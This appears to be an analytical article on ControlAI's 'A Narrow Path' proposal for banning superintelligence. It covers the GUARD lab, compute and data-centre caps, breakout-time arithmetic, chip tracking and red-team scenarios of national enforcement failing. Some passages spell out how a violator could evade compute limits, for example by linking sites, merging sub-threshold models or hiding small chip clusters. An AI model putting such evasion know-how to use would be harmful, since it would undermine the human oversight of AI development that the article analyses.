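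The last question on Wood's list, which nobody has answered there, is who would choose the people in charge of protecting the world from uncontrolled AI, and whether the public would know their names.

### What would happen to the companies?

A LessWrong reader who hoped to shorten the dangerous period of the arms race suggested that GUARD sell stock and subscriptions. But countries that signed were supposed to receive the lab's results in return for accepting limits, and under this scheme they might have to buy them.

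Brundage would bring the companies in as members. The best security engineer and the best safety researcher each help only one company, which may not be the one with the most advanced AI. In a joint project, the companies could check one another's systems. Companies might join to avoid harsher regulation or nationalisation, and chip makers such as Nvidia could gain customers.

The project would grow in small steps so that no company would have to take a large risk at once. One company might commit 1% of its computing power, a second would match it, and the first would then raise its share to 3%. Members could also make promises that take effect only once enough others have made them. Competition law might forbid some of this cooperation without special permission. Brundage leaves open who could sell the results.

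It would be harder to attract the same companies to GUARD. Brundage's project would eventually build AI well beyond human intelligence, while ControlAI wants to forbid that for 20 years. Miotti points out that Sam Altman calls OpenAI a superintelligence research company "before anything else". A company with that aim could pursue it inside Brundage's project but not inside GUARD, so governments would probably have to make it comply.

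### Diplomacy in 2026

In June 2026 Miotti acknowledged that there was "minimal appetite in Washington" for international cooperation and that competition with China was tense, but added that people had said the same about nuclear non-proliferation. Support for a ban on superintelligence had also spread across party lines in the United States, where Susan Rice and Steve Bannon both called for one in autumn 2025. More than 150 lawmakers in Britain and Canada wanted binding limits on the technology. Few of these people were in a position to negotiate a treaty, and they supported a prohibition, which would require much less of governments than a shared laboratory.

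Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* describes continuing work in Shanghai that summer on a proposed World AI Cooperation Organization. Meanwhile, the Trump administration chose a voluntary approach at home that favoured AI adoption, and the EU postponed its rules for high-risk AI by 16 months. A government that avoids binding rules for its own companies is unlikely to accept them from an international board.

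The UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva. It then launched a commission of more than 40 members, including heads of state and executives from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and the Chinese company ZTE, according to Tech Policy Press' *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI*. American and Chinese companies can evidently sit on the same body when it has no power to restrict them. The commission has no members from civil society or universities, and critics protested in an open letter that states and companies should not shape AI governance alone.

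## Could advanced AI development outside the lab be prevented?

GUARD needs limits on everyone else's AI research. If companies or other countries could do the same work, they would keep racing, and the lab could offer its members little that they couldn't get elsewhere. The limits would also have to apply in many countries at once. ControlAI's *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?* opposes a ban on new data centres in the United States alone because it would disarm one country without stopping superintelligence, and argues instead for a global prohibition through conditional agreements.

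Some people doubt that any prohibition could last. As Wood describes their argument in *Preventing unsafe superintelligence* (2024), few countries can train the most powerful models now, but better hardware and software will spread that ability. They conclude that rogue groups will eventually build superintelligence, so a carefully chosen team should build it first. Wood disagrees, partly because narrow AI could also improve monitoring, and partly because fewer people would want to build superintelligence once they understood the danger.

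### What would the rules limit?

Under ControlAI's plan, a regulator in each country would issue separate licences for training, compute and applications. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) lists the thresholds from the plan's April 2025 edition. A developer would need a licence to train a model with more than 10^25 FLOP, about half the compute used to train GPT-4, and could not train one with more than 10^27 FLOP.

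The plan also limits the speed of each data centre. Owners would need a licence for any data centre faster than 10^17 FLOP per second, and none could exceed 10^19. An Nvidia H100 chip performs about 10^15 FLOP per second, so licensing would start at roughly 100 chips and the ban at roughly 10,000. The application licence has no compute threshold and covers changes that make an existing model more capable.

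ControlAI's cap on training compute is far higher than the 10^24 FLOP that Hausenloy and colleagues suggested for MAGIC in 2023. Governments would probably accept the higher cap more readily, but it leaves much more room for dangerous models below it.

Regulators could stop a training run, revoke licences and prosecute individuals. In extreme cases they could dissolve a company and auction its assets. Firms that rent out chips would have to check who their customers are and be able to shut a model down. A reader commenting on *A Narrow Path* worried that these firms would hesitate in an emergency because a shutdown would cost them money. The reader would instead have the regulator control shutdowns and let companies sue if it shut down a model needlessly.

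### How long would a violator need?

The cap on data centres is meant to give inspectors time. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Miotti borrows the idea of breakout time from nuclear arms control. If a data centre is small enough, its owner would have to smuggle in more chips and would still need years to train a forbidden model. Governments could enforce this limit now, without new monitoring technology.

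Suppose a treaty forbids training runs of 10^26 FLOP and limits each data centre to 10^18 useful FLOP per second. A data centre running at that limit would need 10^26 ÷ 10^18 = 10^8 seconds, or about 3.2 years, to complete a forbidden run. ControlAI's own limits, 10^27 FLOP for training and 10^19 FLOP per second, give the same result. Anthony Aguirre's essay *Keep the Future Human* uses the same 10^27 training limit in an example but lets AI systems run at up to 10^20 FLOP per second. A site that fast could finish a forbidden run in under four months.

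*AI Breakout Time*, a LessWrong post from September 2026, models its proposal on the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which aimed to keep the country at least a year away from a bomb. For AI, the post suggests aiming for two to three years, because estimates of AI progress are so uncertain. Governments could still react if they aimed for three years and got one, but perhaps not if they aimed for one and got four months.

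The author also points out that the limits on chips and capability depend on each other. Existing models help researchers build the next ones, so a violator who starts with a better model reaches the dangerous level sooner. A treaty that permits more capable models would have to permit fewer chips to keep the same breakout time.

A violator could also link several legal data centres. Ten sites at ControlAI's cap could finish the forbidden training run in about four months if linking them did not slow the training. Miotti replies that training over the internet is currently inefficient and that countries could detect and sanction it. Regulators would at least have to count all the chips one owner controls, instead of checking each building separately.

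Another problem is that some models give better answers when they compute for longer on each question, and a cap on training doesn't count that work. Miotti concedes that this challenges compute governance but thinks the approach is still viable. The speed limit on data centres helps because it applies whether the chips are training a model or running one.

### What happens as methods improve?

Breakout time gets shorter as algorithms become more efficient. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, developers could reach the same capability a year later with a sixth of the compute, and the violator in the example would need about six months instead of 3.2 years. A violator who waited a year before training would therefore finish after about 18 months in all, sooner than one who started immediately with the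 older algorithms.

The table below applies the same arithmetic to ControlAI's limit of 10^27 FLOP, assuming that each chip does 10^15 useful FLOP per second. An H100 does less than that in real training runs, so the true times would be longer.

| Chips at the site | At the start | One year later | Two years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 4 months | 19 days | 3 days |
| 10,000 | 3.2 years | 6 months | 1 month |
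| 1,000 | 32 years | 5 years | 11 months |
| 100 | 317 years | 53 years | 9 years |

A fixed cap could therefore go out of date quickly. Suppose better methods let a developer train a dangerous model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP. ControlAI's ban would not apply, since the run would use only a twentieth of the limit, but the developer would still need a training licence. After another year of sixfold gains, the same capability would take less than 10^25 FLOP, and anyone could train such a model without one.

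MAGIC's stricter cap of 10^24 FLOP would also become less effective as efficiency improved. If efficiency rose sixfold a year from October 2023, training with 10^24 FLOP three years later would achieve what took about 2 × 10^26 FLOP at the start, ten times the compute of GPT-4.

A LessWrong reader considered the difficulty of preventing advanced AI development outside the lab the main weakness of *A Narrow Path*, because monitoring large data centres does not easily stop people from finding better algorithms.

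One possible reply is to keep lowering the cap, as MAGIC was meant to do. A ControlAI policy brief proposes that a national AI Safety Board define the licensing thresholds. Lowering the cap would work for a while, but a cap that began at 10^27 FLOP and fell sixfold a year would be about 10^23 after five years, and 16 H100 chips can do that much computation in about three months. No inspectorate could find every group of 16 chips, and the plan is supposed to last 20 years.

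Lowering the cap also does nothing about models that already exist. *AI Breakout Time* proposes that governments destroy the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of the most capable ones, starting with GPT-6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5.1. But nobody can recall weights that a developer has published, and according to the post, published models are only six to eight months behind the leading private ones.

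Regulators could instead test capability directly by comparing AI systems with remote workers, as in ControlAI's licensing scheme. Miotti prefers this test to ordinary benchmarks because their scores mostly show how one AI compares with another.

The test would be useful for a company that cooperates, but a secret project would never submit its model. The test also comes after training, when a thief could already copy the system. And because a system fails only when it outperforms the workers, the test leaves no safety margin below the level that Miotti considers dangerous. A regulator could create a margin by setting a lower threshold.

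The ban on AI that improves AI addresses the cause more directly. Miotti's example of a clear violation is using GPT-4 for considerable help in developing GPT-5. Using AI to transcribe a meeting or design chips would be fine. Courts would settle the cases in between.

Another LessWrong reader argued that the ban would be either too unpopular to pass or too weak to be useful. Enforcement would be difficult, because an engineer getting help from a coding model is much harder to detect than a data centre. The ban also allows people to find better algorithms without AI help, which is why Scher and colleagues would restrict some human research as well.

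A compute cap should slow algorithmic progress somewhat, because researchers need compute for their experiments. Some improvements also show their full value only at scale, so people limited to small experiments might overlook the best ideas. Researchers at MIT FutureTech found that modern transformers, the design behind today's language models, were 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. The sixfold rate of progress is probably too high for a world with a working ban, but nobody knows what the rate would be.

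### Could inspectors find the chips?

Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into three tasks: monitoring the chips governments know about, tracking new ones, and finding old ones that have been hidden.

They expect governments to manage the first task. Inspectors would have access to each site and would monitor it with cameras and with meters on its power and network connections. They could rerun part of a declared training run to check that the developer had described it truthfully. If they still had doubts, they could cut the power.

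Monitoring built into the chips would make enforcement cheaper and less intrusive. Miotti calls it the gold standard, because a chip could check whether a training run was authorised and whether the developer's licence was still valid. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that on-chip metering and similar mechanisms do not yet exist at the standard needed for governance, so early enforcement would have to rely on on-site inspections.

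New chips are also fairly easy to track, since so few companies can make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC produces almost all of the most advanced processors, and only three firms make the fast memory that goes with them. In the worst case, governments could stop production. ControlAI's plan may underuse this advantage. In their comparison of eight proposals, Koopmanschap and Barten list the plan as including a registry of chip locations but not production tracking, export controls on chips or protection for whistleblowers.

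Hidden chips are the hardest problem. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Many of the other 4.5 million probably have ordinary owners, but Koopmanschap and Barten think about a million could remain unaccounted for.

Satellites can spot large sites by their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or chiller plants that look too big for such a small building. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. In one test, a program that searched satellite images for data centres found every site above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones.

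ControlAI's cap of about 10,000 chips per data centre is therefore close to the smallest size that satellites can reliably detect. That makes it a good cap at first, but the table shows that after two years of sixfold gains, a site with 1,000 chips could break the limit in under a year. Licensing would start at 100 chips, too few for satellites to detect reliably, so regulators would have to enforce it through sales records and informants.

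These figures also assume that nobody is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out a concealed site of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, although a site near the upper end would be hard to hide. Intelligence agencies may do better, since the 10,000-chip figure comes from a single analysis of public information. If governments tracked all new chips, they would need to search for hidden ones only once, when the treaty began.

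### Are AI chips like uranium?

Miotti bases much of the case for enforcement on a comparison with nuclear technology. A bomb needs uranium or plutonium, and AI also needs a scarce physical input, computing power. The machines that provide it are large, expensive and fairly easy to monitor.

In some ways chips are easier to control than uranium. *AI Breakout Time* compares the machines that make advanced chips with the centrifuges that enrich uranium. Western, Chinese and Russian suppliers can all make most centrifuge parts, but only the Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines for the most advanced chips. It makes about 60 a year, at $200 million to $400 million each, and depends on the German company Carl Zeiss for the optics. A few governments could shut down the whole supply chain by controlling one or two firms.

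The comparison is weaker in other respects. Iran had no bomb when it signed its deal, but companies already own millions of AI chips and have trained very capable models with them. A half-finished AI project can also speed up its own completion, whereas having half the uranium for a bomb doesn't help anyone enrich the rest. And a thief can copy a model, which leaves nothing missing for an inspector to notice.

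The largest difference between limiting uranium and limiting compute is probably that algorithms become more efficient, so the compute needed to build a dangerous AI system keeps falling. The amount of uranium needed for a simple bomb depends on physics and hardly changes, so inspectors can use the same threshold for decades. Nuclear inspection is therefore good evidence that rival countries will let inspectors into sensitive sites, but weak evidence that a fixed limit on compute would last 20 years.

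### How could national enforcement fail?

ControlAI wants national regulators to have adequate independence from politicians. A red-team study of Phase 0 from an Apart Research event argues that true independence is unrealistic in China. Officials and companies there could press a regulator to accept one small exception after another, until an AI company was working towards superintelligence and the regulator either didn't know or was helping to hide it.

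Local governments in China could obstruct inspections even if Beijing fully supported the treaty. China promotes local officials partly based on economic growth in their areas, so they might protect a successful AI company from inspectors. The study cites the campaign against air pollution that began in 2013. Local governments in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and disabled monitors to protect their industries, and stopped only when the central government sent its own inspection teams.

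A company could also evade the rules by itself. In one of the study's scenarios, a company trains several models, each below the compute threshold and partly on grey-market chips, then merges them into a much more capable system, and its internal review board approves the paperwork. Regulators could apply the threshold to the combined compute used for all the models, but they would still have to find out that the models were part of one system.

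The author suggests that the treaty should require regulators to be competent and open to inspection, instead of independent. China's civil nuclear industry already works this way. Its regulators sit within ministries led by the Communist Party, and IAEA inspectors visit. This is sensible advice for other countries too, since a president or a powerful company could also pressure an American regulator. The author notes that the United States and the leading AI companies may currently be a bigger obstacle than China.

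The most serious risk identified in "A Narrow Path" is that a government might change its mind about complying. China has a reason to comply now because it struggles to make the best chips at scale and needs foreign suppliers. Once it can make its own, the threat of losing access will matter much less, and other countries will no longer have the same control over supply through TSMC and ASML. "A Narrow Path" proposes offering China benefits from the beginning, including a prominent role in GUARD, although the lab would not be created until Phase 1.
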